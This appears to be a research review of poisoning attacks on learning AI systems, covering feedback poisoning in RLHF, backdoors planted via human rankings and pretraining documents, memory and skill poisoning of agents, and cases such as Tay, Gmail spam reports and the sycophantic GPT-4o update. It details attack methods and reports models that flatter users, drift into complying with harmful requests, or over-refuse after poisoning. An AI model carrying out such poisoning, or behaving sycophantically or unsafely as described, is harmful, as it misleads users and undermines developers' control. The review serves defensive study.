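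XFED addresses the objection about coordination but not the one about numbers, because Mouri and colleagues still assume that 20% of participants are malicious. Their results also conflict with those of Xie and colleagues, who report that PoisonedFL raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 3% to 89% against the FLAME defence. When Mouri and colleagues ran PoisonedFL against FLAME, accuracy on the digits fell by less than 4 points. Xie and colleagues gave participants dissimilar data and had the server pick a tenth of them each round, whereas Mouri and colleagues used similar data and included every participant in every round. Either difference might matter, but the gap is so large that neither result is a good guide to how a real system would fare.

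### Separating watching from everything else

Few of these comparisons isolate how much an attacker gains by watching the model train, because the attackers usually also differ in how far ahead they plan, how much they can alter, or what they know about other participants.

The best candidate is Xie and colleagues' comparison of different versions of PoisonedFL. In every version, the attacker pushed the model in a fixed direction, but in some, the attacker didn't adjust the size of the push to the model's progress. Those versions did less damage to defended servers because the server could filter out pushes that were too large or didn't resemble honest updates.

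How much the adjustment can add depends on how the server combines participants' updates. With plain averaging, it adds almost nothing on handwritten digits, since participants who send random updates already drive the error rate to 90%, the same as under PoisonedFL. With a trimmed mean, random updates leave the error rate at 3%, compared with 89% for PoisonedFL. Watching can account for only part of that 86-point gap, because some of it comes from always pushing in the same direction, which the attacker can choose before training starts.

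Researchers could measure the benefit of adapting more cleanly with a replay. They would record everything an adaptive attacker sends during one training run, then send the same poison at the same points in a second run with different honest data. The attacker's plan, powers and share of the data would be identical, but the poison would no longer respond to the model being trained. Any fall in the damage, averaged over many runs, would show how much that attack gained from the attacker's reactions to the model and data.

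## Experiments on language models trained from human feedback

A chatbot that learns from its users' votes would suit such a replay well, because each release shows outsiders how the last round of votes changed the model. Researchers have been running poisoning experiments on training from human feedback since 2023, but they have nearly always prepared the poison in advance and trained the model on it once. These experiments provide plenty of evidence about how little poison an attacker needs, but very little about what an attacker gains by watching the model train.

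### Where an outsider can act

When a developer uses RLHF on ordinary users' feedback, an outsider can act directly at only two stages, the prompt and the rating:

| Stage | What an outsider controls | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The whole message | The whole message |
| Answer | Only what the prompt leads the model to write | The full text |
| Rating | Their own vote, or any behaviour that the developer counts as a vote | Only their own vote |
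| Selection and training | Nothing directly | Nothing |
| Release | Nothing | The new checkpoint's answers to any test prompt |

The release lets the attacker measure progress. If the old checkpoint gave a certain false answer 5% of the time and the new one gives it 10% of the time, an attacker who collects about 430 answers from each has an 80% chance of detecting the rise, according to a standard sample-size formula. But they can't be sure that their own votes caused it, because honest votes also change the model, sometimes for the worse, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

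Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a loop of this kind at Meta, where people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight versions of the model between July 2024 and April 2025, or about one every five weeks. It tested new versions on randomly chosen users for seven days, so an attacker with some accounts on the old model and some on the new one could have compared them side by side.

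Votes affected these models only indirectly. Trained annotators supplied the main reward signal, and Nie and colleagues found that signals from users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They used thumbs-up reactions, and whether the user continued the conversation, only to help choose which answers to train on. To remove redundancy, Meta also discarded prompts that closely resembled others. This would probably also discard most of an attacker's votes if the attacker kept submitting small variations on one prompt.

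Cursor's training depends more directly on users' behaviour. Each five-hour training cycle for its coding model uses billions of tokens, or word fragments, from users' sessions. When Cursor described its autocomplete model, releasing a checkpoint and gathering enough user responses for another round of training took between an hour and a half and two hours. An attacker could see results the same day, but their share of the data would be tiny.

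### Rewarding the model's own answers

In the study by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker can vote on the model's answers but can't write them. The attacker can still influence the answers by putting the text they want the model to produce in the prompt. They supply a true statement and a false one, have the model pick between them at random, and upvote the false one when the model picks it.

A simplified calculation shows why an even split works well. Suppose the model has only two possible answers to a prompt and gives the false one with probability p. An upvote pushes the model towards that answer with a force proportional to 1 − p, because the model has less left to learn as p approaches 1. The attacker gets a false answer to upvote in a share p of attempts. The average push per prompt is therefore proportional to

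p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5 and about five times smaller at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95. An attacker with plenty of prompts but few votes would prefer a rarer answer, because each upvote on it has more effect.

The models' responses to the study's prompts were split fairly close to evenly. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it 47% and 68% of the time. Because the instruction to choose at random creates the uncertainty, an attacker can write such prompts without knowing much about the current model.

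For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues simulated a log of user feedback instead of collecting votes through a live service. The log usually contained 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned. They trained Zephyr-7B on it with KTO, a method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes, and then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement.

Before the attack, the model chose false claims about invented animals 5% of the time. Afterwards it chose them 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question the attacker wanted the model to get wrong. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the attack.

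The fake news attack also worked with much less poison. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues consider the starting rate of 34% a disadvantage for the attack, because the model was already unreliable on these questions. That starting rate may have helped instead, since a model that already gives the false answer a third of the time needs a smaller change than one that almost never does.

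### Where the votes had little effect

The invented facts rarely appeared when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples in a log of 5,000, it went back to its original answers about both the animals and the financial news. The false claims appeared in 16% of answers in a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, but no ordinary user could supply half of a large provider's feedback.

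The multiple-choice results may make the attack look stronger than it is, because the poisoned prompts and the test both asked the model to pick one of two statements. The model may have partly learned which statement to pick in that format.

For comparison, the researchers in the same study put false answers to plain questions directly into the training data, which no user can do. The model then repeated the false claims in 93% of open-ended answers. The training method can therefore teach invented facts from only 200 examples, but a user has no way to make the model give the false answer to the plain question, and so cannot upvote it.

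Insecure code was easier to teach. After the attack, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions left out a standard security check on web connections. In the two-way test, it chose the insecure version 53% of the time, which is close to chance, so the open-ended result is more worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overriding what it knows.

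The choice of training method also made a large difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Under DPO, the reported effect on invented facts was only 11% in multiple-choice questions, relative to the model before training, and 5% in open-ended answers. The paper calls this comparable to the KTO result, but its figures don't support that.

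### Attackers who rank answers

In the earliest studies, the attacker is an annotator who ranks pairs of answers. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who wants a model to write longer answers, which cost more to generate. The attacker reverses 5% of the rankings in a safety dataset, looking for pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer than the preferred one and using a clean reward model to avoid reversals that would obviously damage safety.

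After training, the poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's for 73.1% of prompts. When the attacker reversed randomly chosen rankings from the pairs in which the longer answer had lost, the figure was 57.1%. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with the careful selection, and to 13.7% with random reversals.

The 16-point difference shows how much an attacker can gain by studying the dataset. A sample-adaptive attacker has a similar advantage, but this attacker also has a clean reward model to test reversals on. Neither version of the attack responds to the model during training.

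Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested how a backdoor planted in human feedback affects the reward model and the final chatbot. The attacker ranks harmful answers above harmless ones whenever the prompt contains a trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) lowered the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the backdoor reached the final chatbot only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100).

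The second stage protects the chatbot because the attacker no longer ranks answers. The chatbot writes new answers to the training prompts, and the reward model scores them. A slightly distorted reward model may not score harmful answers highly enough, or the chatbot may rarely produce any. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic needed less poison, about 3%.

Rando and Tramèr used comparisons that other researchers had collected, so they couldn't easily choose prompts to suit the model they were attacking. They warned that the attack might behave differently if the developer collected feedback during training, which is the situation of an attacker who votes on each new checkpoint.

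### Poison that grows from round to round

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) assumes a more powerful attacker, who can add complete examples, including the answers, to a public dataset. The attacker wants the chatbot to mention a certain company or group favourably or unfavourably. The poisoned examples make up 1 to 5% of the data.

The developer first trains the chatbot to imitate the preferred answers and trains a reward model on the same dataset. Training then continues in rounds:

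1. The chatbot writes 32 answers to each prompt.
2. The reward model picks the best one.
3. The developer trains the chatbot on the winning answers, and the next round begins.

This procedure, called best-of-N training, can quickly amplify a rare behavior. Suppose the chatbot mentions a soft drink in 5% of its answers, and the reward model always ranks those answers first. The chance that at least one of the 32 answers mentions the drink is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%, so most of the answers used in the next round of training would mention it. If the starting rate were 1%, the chance would be about 28%.

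Results with the actual reward models were less consistent, but the effect still grew over three rounds in most cases. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested six targets with two sentiments and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted became more common and reached at least 10% of answers, which happened in 18 of the 24 cases. In 10 of the 12 cases with a favourable message, the chatbot ended up including it in at least 95% of answers. Unfavourable messages were harder to teach, and in five cases they appeared in at most 3% of answers.

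The attacker did nothing between rounds. The poisoned reward model stayed the same throughout, and each round trained the chatbot on more of the answers that the reward model scored highly. An effect that grows over several releases therefore does not prove that someone is adjusting the attack.

No one rated the chatbot's new answers between rounds either. In a live service, users would probably complain about a chatbot that praised a soft drink when they had asked about something else. Baumgärtner and colleagues call such a result over-aggressive and suggest that an attacker might want mentions only for certain prompts. An attacker who could test each checkpoint might instead stop voting once mentions were frequent enough to be useful but too rare to attract attention. This resembles holding the running average close to a particular wrong number, a task in which watching does help the attacker.

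Using separate sources of data for the reward model and the chatbot's first stage of training can weaken the attack. When the researchers used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned chatbot's answers, it selected few containing the mention the attacker wanted until most of the answers contained it. Filtering out the poisoned examples would be less promising, because they closely resemble the clean ones.

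### How many poisoned examples are enough?

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, a large provider's size gives it some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found no such protection in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge collections of text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

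About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work on every size of model tested, while 100 were too few. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. These models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this didn't prevent the attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already finished its main training, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

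These results don't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial chatbot. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviours might take more examples.

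It is less clear whether a near-constant number of poisoned examples is also enough when attackers poison feedback. The fake news experiments by Hillel and colleagues suggest it might be, since success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes. Rando and Tramèr took the opposite view after finding that two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%. But the second pass repeated the clean examples as well as the poisoned ones. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned comparisons fixed and add clean ones.

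The timing of the poison also made some difference. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same training batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. If so, an attacker would do better to spread their votes over time, which they can plan in advance without watching the model train.

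### No test yet of an attacker who reacts

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to train a language model through several rounds of feedback in which the attacker tests each release and uses the results to change the next votes. Recent work still concentrates on poison that the attacker fixes in advance. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, the attacker can only reverse labels in an existing dataset. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026), Feng, Qu and colleagues attacked a model that updates after each message in a conversation, but they wrote all the messages beforehand and did not adapt them to the model's replies.

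The study by Sanderson and colleagues comes closest to an attack over several rounds, because it combines poison in two stages of training. They first planted a backdoor in the examples of good answers that a chatbot learns to imitate. The backdoor worked in over 90% of tests after that stage, but almost never after a second stage of training on clean rankings. A developer who tested the finished model might conclude that the backdoor was gone.

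Poisoning the second stage changed this result. When that stage used a reward model, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models. With DPO and a total of 1.5% poison, poisoning only the second stage gave a success rate of 92.8%, while splitting the poison between the stages gave 100%. In one three-stage test, a clean DPO stage between the two poisoned ones suppressed the first backdoor so thoroughly that a poisoned reward model couldn't restore it.

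An attacker who could test the model between stages would know whether the backdoor had survived and how much more poison to add. Sanderson and colleagues set the amounts of poison in advance. Outsiders usually can't test a model between these stages, but they can test it between releases, when a new round of votes could have a similar effect to the poisoned second stage.

The open-ended results in the study by Hillel and colleagues give the strongest reason to expect that watching would help the user. At first, the user can't upvote a false answer to the plain question because the model never gives one. But if a first round of votes makes the model occasionally give one, the user can ask the plain question repeatedly and upvote the false answer whenever it appears. At the 16% rate from the preliminary test, p(1 − p) is about 0.13, more than half of its maximum. The user would then be supplying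 much the same kind of example that taught the model to make the false claims in 93% of open-ended answers.

To do this, the attacker has to know when the false answer begins to appear and which wordings produce it, and has to replace prompts as they stop being useful. For example, if the first round succeeds, the model may pick the false statement 95% of the time when asked to choose at random, and further votes on that choice would change the model little.

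A static attacker could imitate part of this plan by scheduling a switch from one kind of prompt to another. If the model changed predictably, the schedule might work almost as well as watching the model. Slow releases and heavy filtering would also reduce the number of useful observations. How much an attacker gains by watching is therefore an open question, but a small-scale study could measure it with little compute. Each training run in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues took less than an hour on a single high-end graphics processor, so a five-round comparison would need less than five hours of training for each attacker.

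Souly and colleagues argue that publishing attacks helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. That is true of a single training run, but when a developer keeps collecting feedback, the attacker can also inspect the trained model and try again. The attacker could learn something about what a filter misses, even if it removes most of the poisoned votes, by using different wording for different false claims and checking which of them appear in the next release.

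## Experiments on agents that learn from what they meet in use

An agent with a memory can change its behaviour by the next conversation, whereas a user who votes on a chatbot's answers has to wait for the next release to see the effect. Suppose a small company gives such an agent access to its email and lets it pay routine invoices. Anyone who knows the company's email address can send the agent a message, which may affect what it pays the following week.

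An agent can learn from use in three ways. It can store notes on past tasks and retrieve them later. It can rewrite its own instructions, tools or skills. Its developer can also train its parameters on a log of its actions and their results, as Cursor does with users' sessions.

| What changes | What an attacker can write | When behaviour can change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memories | Requests, emails, web pages and files that the agent reads | In the next session | Delete the entry and everything derived from it |
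| Instructions, tools or skills | Tasks for the agent, or material it meets during a task | After the agent next revises its skills | Restore an earlier version |
| Parameters | Log entries or rewards, usually by tampering with the system that records them | After the next round of training and release | Return to earlier parameters, or retrain |

The attacker can't always see a change in the agent when it happens. Someone who shares the agent's memory can check by asking it a question, but an attacker who sends it an email may learn nothing unless the poisoned behaviour reaches them, for example because the agent forwards them an invoice.

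### Training on poisoned experience

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) describes an early experiment on reinforcement learning with neural networks, in which the attacker sees each state, action and reward but doesn't know the learning algorithm or how the environment works. Whenever the agent's action differs from the one the attacker wants, the attacker lowers the reward in proportion to the difference. In simulations of a car climbing a hill and a running robot, the agents came to act much as the attacker wanted.

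When the attacker's budget ran out during training, the agents mostly kept to the actions the attack had taught them. They seldom tried the alternatives, so they received few unaltered rewards that could have corrected them. Xu and Singh's attack follows a fixed rule, as the non-adaptive attack on Q-learning did, although they call theirs adaptive.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, describe a more recent attack that poisons an agent's world model, the learned simulator it uses to plan, and leaves its rewards unchanged. Before each move, their main test agent simulates 512 possible action sequences, each three steps long, and carries out the first action of the best one. If the simulator is wrong about where an action leads, the agent will choose badly.

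The developer trains the world model on a million clean transitions, each recording a state, an action and the state that followed. The developer then fine-tunes it on 5,000 transitions recorded while the agent was in use. The attacker has broken into the logging system and can change the recorded outcome of 500 (10%) of these.

The attacker first searches for a target world model that makes the agent plan badly but stays close to the truth. They then pick the 500 transitions that fit this target worst and alter them so that training on the log pushes the parameters towards it. A penalty keeps the alterations about as large as the model's ordinary prediction errors.

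In the main tests, the attacker was white-box: they knew the model's parameters and training method. The agent's average score fell by 4% to 25% across twelve simulated tasks. For a running dog, it fell from 637 to 478 with the designed alterations and to 607 with random ones. But random alterations did more damage than designed ones in two of the tasks.

In these tests, the attacker prioritized stealth. The score for a walking humanoid fell only from 868 to 775 in the main test, but with a weaker penalty it fell from 866 to 521. Adding clean data until the log held 25,000 transitions, while keeping the number of poisoned ones at 500, brought the score back up to 679. The poisoning rate clearly mattered here, whereas Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference to backdoors in language models.

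Hu and colleagues also tested a gray-box attacker, who doesn't know the victim's parameters. This attacker prepared the poison on a world model for one task and used it against a different model trained on many tasks. Average scores fell by 19% on one task and 18% on another, but they varied so much between attempts that these figures are only suggestive. The attacker also used a much weaker stealth penalty.

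Screening the log did little to stop the white-box attack. One detector, which tracked prediction errors along each recorded sequence, flagged 8% of poisoned sequences and 6% of clean ones in a task where a robot pushes an object. A training method that discards the transitions with the largest errors made the attack's effect worse in a test on the humanoid, where the average score fell to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poison caused the method to discard clean transitions.

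Checking the finished model looks more promising. On the pushing task, its prediction errors in use roughly doubled, from 8% to 17%. A developer who compared the model's predictions with what happened could notice this, but by then the agent would already be acting on the faulty model.

The white-box attacker alters the model's internal encoding of each state directly. A real attacker might not be able to do this, and would then have to find sensor readings that produce the same encoding. The white-box attacker also prepares all the poison in advance, and the model is fine-tuned only once. The experiments therefore show what an attacker can do with full knowledge of the starting model, but not what they would gain by seeing the result and poisoning a second round.

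### Planting a memory

An agent with a large memory can't reread all of it for every task. It usually turns each stored record into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When a request arrives, the agent retrieves the few records whose embeddings are closest to the request's and uses them as examples to follow.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) exploits this with a backdoor. The attacker can write directly into the memory and knows how the agent computes embeddings. They search for a trigger phrase that moves the embedding of any request containing it far from those of ordinary requests and close to those of the poisoned records. Requests without the phrase still retrieve normal records.

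The experiments covered agents for driving, answering questions and handling hospital records, with 20, 4 and 2 poisoned records respectively. These made up less than 0.1% of the memory for the first two agents and about 0.3% for the third. When a request contained the trigger, the agent retrieved only poisoned records in 81.2% of cases, and the harmful outcome occurred in 62.6%. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by only 0.74% on average.

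The 62.6% figure probably overstates the poison's effect. In one test of the question-answering agent, a rival attack filled the retrieved examples with poison only 1.2% of the time but still scored 45.1% on the same measure. Agents also make mistakes when nobody attacks them, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often the harmful outcome occurs without an attack.

Few attackers can write directly into an agent's memory. MINJA, an attack introduced in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), does not need that access. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. In the paper's hospital example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's records.

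The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false reason for looking up patient B. The agent follows this reasoning and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats this, shortening the false reason each time, and the earlier records help the agent fill in what is missing. Eventually the stored question looks ordinary, but the stored reasoning still replaces patient A with patient B. When a doctor asks about patient A, the agent may retrieve this record and copy its reasoning.

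Dong and colleagues tested agents for hospital records, online shopping and general questions. In each attempt to swap one patient, drug, product or term for another, the attacker sent 10 or 15 poisoned requests, mixed with 30 or 50 from other users. The agents gave the malicious reasoning in response to 98.2% of the attacker's requests and 76.8% of the victims' later questions.

### How much genuine memories help

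In these experiments, the shopping and general-question agents started with empty memories, and the hospital agent started with four records. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of requests from other users from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one hospital database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On another hospital database and in the shopping test, the rate stayed above 80%. Dong and colleagues suggest the drop occurred because questions in the first database are short and similar in form, so records about other patients compete with the poisoned ones.

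In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the hospital attack with six genuine records already in memory, two of them about the victim. The success rate fell from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 53% to zero with a small Llama model. Increasing the number of poisoned requests from two to four made no significant difference.

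The protection was weaker when the agent retrieved more records for each question, which made it more likely to retrieve poisoned ones. With ten records instead of three, the attack worked 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital's millions of records would make the attack very difficult. Their evidence is thin because they tested only one pair of patients, sent far fewer poisoned requests than Dong and colleagues did, and retrieved records by comparing spelling instead of meaning. The total number of records may matter less than how many closely resemble the victim's question. Millions of records about other people would do little to protect a new patient with no history, unless those records were worded like the victim's question.

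Later studies dropped more of the early assumptions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes earlier attacks for giving the attacker direct access to the memory or the agent. It also notes that one attack had to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. *MemPoison* (2026) attacks agents that keep only selected information from each conversation. The attacker can only converse normally with the agent and has to design poison that survives this selection.

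*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who place material in web pages, documents, emails and other sources that an agent reads during its work, but who can't talk to the agent as users. The attacks succeeded about half the time on average against two existing agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. The system that wrote and retrieved memories more aggressively was easier to exploit.

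### What deleting a memory leaves behind

Suppose an email leads the company's agent to store a false note that the company wants copies of all invoices sent to an outside address. Months later, the agent retrieves the note, forwards an invoice to that address, and stores a record of doing so. If staff delete the false note, the agent still has the record of forwarding the invoice.

The test in *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) separates persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, in which later sessions copy the poison into other entries. The attacker's only action is to add text to one result from a tool, such as an email search. The test includes 155 sequences of tasks, some with dozens of sessions, and compares five memory systems.

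All five systems were vulnerable, including when the agent used a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna. In the test, the agent does not write retrieved notes back to memory, so the poison can spread only through the agent's later actions, observations and answers. A system that stored the retrieved notes again might spread the poison faster.

Deleting memories can therefore reverse the change only if staff find all the copies. Even then, it won't bring back invoices that the agent has already forwarded. If the developer has already trained the agent on a log in which forwarding invoices looks like a normal part of the job, the agent's parameters would need repair as well.

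### Successful tasks that teach the wrong skill

An agent might reasonably pay a small invoice from a regular supplier without asking anyone. If it then writes itself a skill for paying this supplier's invoices without asking, and leaves out the condition that they be small, the supplier can get a large invoice paid without anyone approving it.

*SkillPoison* (2026) presents an attack based on this kind of mistake. The attacker supplies genuinely successful experiences, and the agent generalizes them into a skill that does harm elsewhere. Checking that each task succeeded won't catch the poison, because success shows only that the behaviour was right under that task's conditions.

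*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes a narrower attack, in which the attacker only sends requests. The evolver turns the records of the resulting tasks into a skill that misbehaves when a trigger is present. This can happen even if the developer trusts the evolver and it works as designed.

Poison can also make an agent too cautious. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that learns rules from the attacks it catches. The attacker launches a real attack and lets the defence catch it, so that the defence learns a rule that is too broad. The defence still blocks the original attack, so it passes a test that repeats that attack, but it now blocks legitimate actions too.

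A skill that the agent keeps improving may be harder to repair than a stored note. Dash and colleagues point out that such agents treat every step that runs without an error as confirmed. If an attacker has slipped in a harmful step, the agent may build later steps around it, and removing the harmful step could then break the skill.

### Drift without an attacker

Some of these changes happen when nobody is attacking. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up experience from harmless web and household tasks, without changing the model's parameters, then gave them harmful requests. All seven models became less safe on all three sets of tests. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful web requests before it had any experience and 50% afterwards. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure rose from 17% to 23%.

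The cause was the content of the memories, not just the longer prompt. GPT-4o's figure was 51% with the retrieved memories and 38% when the researchers replaced them with an equal amount of extra instructions. The memories showed the agent how to finish tasks but not when to refuse them. Retrieving more of them made the agent less safe, even though each one was harmless.

The agents didn't recover as they gained more experience, and in a longer test their safety was still declining after 800 steps. Adding examples of refusals to the memory reduced the problem, but the agents began to refuse harmless requests.

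This makes an attack harder to recognize. If the company's agent starts approving payments that it would once have questioned, the cause could be a dishonest supplier or a long run of honest invoices. In either case, staff could restore the agent's earlier behavior by clearing its memory, since the parameters haven't changed.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that even regular testing that records every update can miss drift if the criterion for accepting updates has changed too. For example, an agent that judges its own work might gradually lower its standards, so that each new skill passes a slightly easier test than the last. Staff could avoid this by keeping a fixed set of test cases that the agent can't alter.

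### Would it pay to test the poison?

In the memory experiments described here, the attacker doesn't adapt to the victim agent's behavior. Chen and colleagues fix the trigger and the poisoned records in advance. In Dong and colleagues' study, the attacker can see the agent's answers but shortens the false explanation on a fixed schedule.

Yang and colleagues come closer to testing an attacker who watches the model learn. In one version of their test, a language model tries different wordings of the poison in a separate practice environment and revises them based on the results. This raised the attack's success by about 2 to 31%, depending on the memory system. But the attacker learns only how that type of memory works, not what the victim's memory contains or how the victim has changed since the attack began.

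Sunil and colleagues tried 50 wordings of the attack. With genuine records in memory, about one in 15 worked on GPT-4o-mini. If the memory is shared, a real attacker could plant one wording, ask the agent about the patient, and try another if the answer was still correct.

Testing can hinder the attacker, however, because the hospital agent stores every exchange, including the test question. A test after a failed attempt adds another correct record about the patient, which makes the next attempt harder, while a test after a successful attempt adds another wrong record and strengthens the attack. An attacker who sent many wordings without testing any of them would avoid adding those correct records, so it isn't obvious which approach would work better.

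An attacker's advantage from testing the agent is clearer once staff start deleting poisoned records, because the attacker can detect the deletions with a single question and start planting new records the same day.

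## What deployed systems have shown

Nobody has publicly documented an attacker watching a deployed system learn and adjusting the poisoned data in response. People have tried to corrupt what chatbots, spam filters and assistants were learning, and some of them may have changed their data after testing the results.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft had trained it on public data and on material by professional comedians, and planned for it to learn more language from its conversations. A few hours after the launch, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay soon began posting similar messages.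 Within 16 hours it had tweeted more than 95,000 times, and Microsoft suspended it.

It's unclear how much Tay, a Microsoft chatbot often cited as a case of data poisoning, learned from its users. Tay had a "repeat after me" function that made it post whatever a user typed, which requires no learning. *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (The Verge, 2016) reports, from a search of Tay's tweets, that many of the nastiest were copies of this kind, but that Tay produced others without being told what to say. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum cites the same reply as evidence that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language.

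One strange reply is weak evidence of 4chan's influence. A program trained on public text would already have been exposed to mentions of Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, and could have combined them without any help from 4chan. Tay's output also didn't move steadily in one direction. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but had also written "i love feminism now".

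Microsoft could have investigated this by asking copies of Tay saved at different hours the same neutral questions. In its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company took responsibility for not foreseeing the abuse, but PCWorld noted that it didn't explain how the attack worked. Microsoft had earlier told reporters that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns", which suggests that learning contributed but doesn't show how much.

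The trolls could see Tay's replies within seconds and copy whatever had worked for someone else. This was adaptive poisoning only if their earlier messages changed Tay and they then chose new messages in response to the change, and nobody has shown that either happened.

### Campaigns against Gmail's spam filter

The evidence of deliberate poisoning is much stronger for Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google's Elie Bursztein (2018) describes advanced spammer groups that report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift what the filter accepts. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

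Bursztein doesn't say how many reports the spammers submitted, what share of the training data they supplied or whether any attempt changed the filter. In a 2008 laboratory study, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. That figure doesn't transfer easily to Gmail, which combines several classifiers with a system that scores senders' reputations. An attacker who corrupts one classifier still has to get past the others.

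The spammers could have tested the filter from their own Gmail accounts. Bursztein writes that attackers constantly probe classifiers, and that black-market services will test a malicious file against every antivirus program. He advises developers to reveal as little as possible about the classifier's decisions, as late as possible. But the probing he describes helps attackers change a message until it gets past the current filter, and he doesn't mention anyone using it to plan the next round of false reports.

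Four attempts in a few months could have come from one group that tried again after each failure, one group following a fixed plan, or four unrelated groups. Comparing the dates of the attempts with the dates Google retrained the filter might help distinguish these explanations, but Bursztein gives no retraining dates.

He also describes attackers who use feedback to make systems penalize legitimate content. In 2017, for example, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. The campaign shows how readily people will organize to abuse a feedback system, but fake ratings lower an app's average score whether or not any model learns from them.

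### The GPT-4o update

In 2025, user ratings helped change ChatGPT in a way its developer didn't want, even though nobody was attacking it. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

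OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 10%, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. A developer can therefore reverse what the model learns without any change in how people vote. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

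OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Such tests measure the thumbs-up rate, among other things. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on that measure, so the test was a poor check on the new reward signal. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

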